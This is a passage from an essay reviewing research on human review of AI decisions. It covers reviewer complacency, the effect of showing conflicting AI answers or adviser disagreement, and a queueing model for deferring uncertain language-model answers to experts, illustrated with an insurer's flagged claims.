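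Reviewers' habits can also change over months. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The average approval rate rose from 30.5% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.6% in the second half. Reviewers may have become less careful, but the code may also have improved, and the researchers didn't measure whether the approvals were right.

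Experience of an AI's mistakes does not necessarily make people more critical. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to a medicine. The treatment results showed that all the patients were equally sensitive, but the physicians struggled to learn this.

Reviewers may also hurry when there is too much to read. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs to review, L is the time a proper review takes, and C is the reviewers' total time.

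Suppose the insurer's staff could review 400 flagged decisions carefully, correcting 80% of the wrong ones and overturning 3% of the right ones. They would correct 80 errors and create nine, a net gain of 71. If they rushed through all 800, their rates might worsen to 50% and 8%. They would then correct 100 errors but create 48, so a manager who counted only corrections would prefer the rushed review even though its net gain would be only 52.

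*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating reviewers between tasks and tracking how often they disagree with the AI. If they disagree less over time, the AI may have improved or the reviewers may have become less careful. Adding known errors to the work they review would help distinguish these explanations.

### Does it help to show the contradiction?

The debugging studies are a reason to show reviewers the conflicting answers behind a flag, but experiments on whether this improves their decisions have had mixed results.

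Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) report the most encouraging evidence in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people hard factual questions along with a language model's responses. People agreed with the model's wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent, and 69.7% of the time when it contradicted itself. But only three of the wrong answers had contradictory explanations, and none of the right answers did, so the experiment couldn't show whether contradictions also make people less likely to agree with right answers. This matters for the insurer because three-quarters of its flagged decisions are right, and reviewers might reject some of them.

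Mishra and colleagues showed some participants two further assessments from the same AI, one based only on the car's photographs and one based only on its specifications. People followed the AI's overall advice more often when these two assessments agreed, but when the two conflicted, people behaved much as they did without the extra assessments. Across all the cars, the share of wrong advice that people overrode fell from 41.9% to 35.8%.

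The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not its assessments agreed. Ignoring a conflict was therefore reasonable in the experiment, whereas the insurer's flagged decisions are far more likely than others to be wrong. Agreement still persuaded the participants, who had no way to know that it didn't indicate accuracy. Some users in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), who saw ten answers to the same question, also took agreement as a sign of accuracy. An insurer therefore shouldn't tell people who review a random sample that a decision passed its consistency checks, because this could make them miss the errors the sample is meant to find.

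Disagreement can make people rely more on their own judgment, which can make their decisions better or worse. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked people to make a prediction, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000, and then showed them the predictions of up to five AI advisers. The table shows what people did on the income task when they disagreed with the majority of three advisers.

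| | All three advisers agreed | One adviser dissented |
|---|---|---|
| Kept their own right answer when the majority was wrong | 21% | 60% |
| Switched to the majority's answer when it was right | 90% | 46% |

The dissenting adviser protected people from bad advice but also made them reject good advice. When five advisers split three to two, seeing their advice did not significantly improve accuracy.

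Another option is to show reviewers the arguments for each side. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people to judge AI answers, half of them wrong, to difficult science and mathematics problems. People who saw arguments for and against each answer judged 60.4% correctly, compared with 53.8% for those who saw only the answer. With 25 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance. People who saw the model's full reasoning also judged 60.4% correctly, but they accepted more of the wrong answers.

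None of these experiments tests the insurer's situation, in which trained reviewers see two conflicting answers from one system and most of the flagged decisions are right. The insurer could run a trial by showing reviewers the conflicting answers in a random half of the flagged files. It would need about 250 wrong decisions in each half to detect a rise from 58% to 70% in the share that reviewers catch. It should also tell reviewers that about one flagged decision in four is wrong, so that they don't treat a flag as proof of an error.

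### Waiting for an expert

If the insurer held every flagged decision until someone reviewed it, 800 files would join the queue each month and 400 would leave. After six months, 2,400 customers would be waiting, and the original decision would have been right for about three-quarters of them.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models this problem. A language model answers each question 20 times, and the system uses how consistent the answers are to decide whether to issue the answer or send the question to an expert. The best policy follows Chow's rule, except that it also counts the extra waiting the question would add to the queue as a reason against review.

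In the experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. An expert completes a review in 35% of rounds. If no more questions were due, the system should send a question to an empty review queue when its answer had more than about a 31% chance of being wrong. With five others waiting, the threshold would be about 73%. So an insurer should raise its threshold for review when it has a backlog, rather than use the same one every week.

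The system also has to estimate the model's accuracy at each level of self-consistency, but only reviews show whether an answer was right. If a few lucky results make a level look safe, the system stops sending those questions for review and may never correct the error. Saketos and colleagues therefore have it treat accuracy at each level as low until reviews show otherwise.

Taking self-consistency at face value worked worst on a set of medical exam questions. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger of two small Qwen models was right only 79% of the time. A method that took self-consistency at face value fell short of the best possible policy by 20 to 65 times as much as the researchers' best learning method did. On two sets of mathematics problems, taking it at face value worked about as well as their standard method.

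Their model assumes that experts are always right and that delay is equally harmful for every question. But delay matters more for some insurance claims than for others. An insurer can pay a customer now and add any shortfall after a review, though a family with a burst pipe may need an answer the same day.
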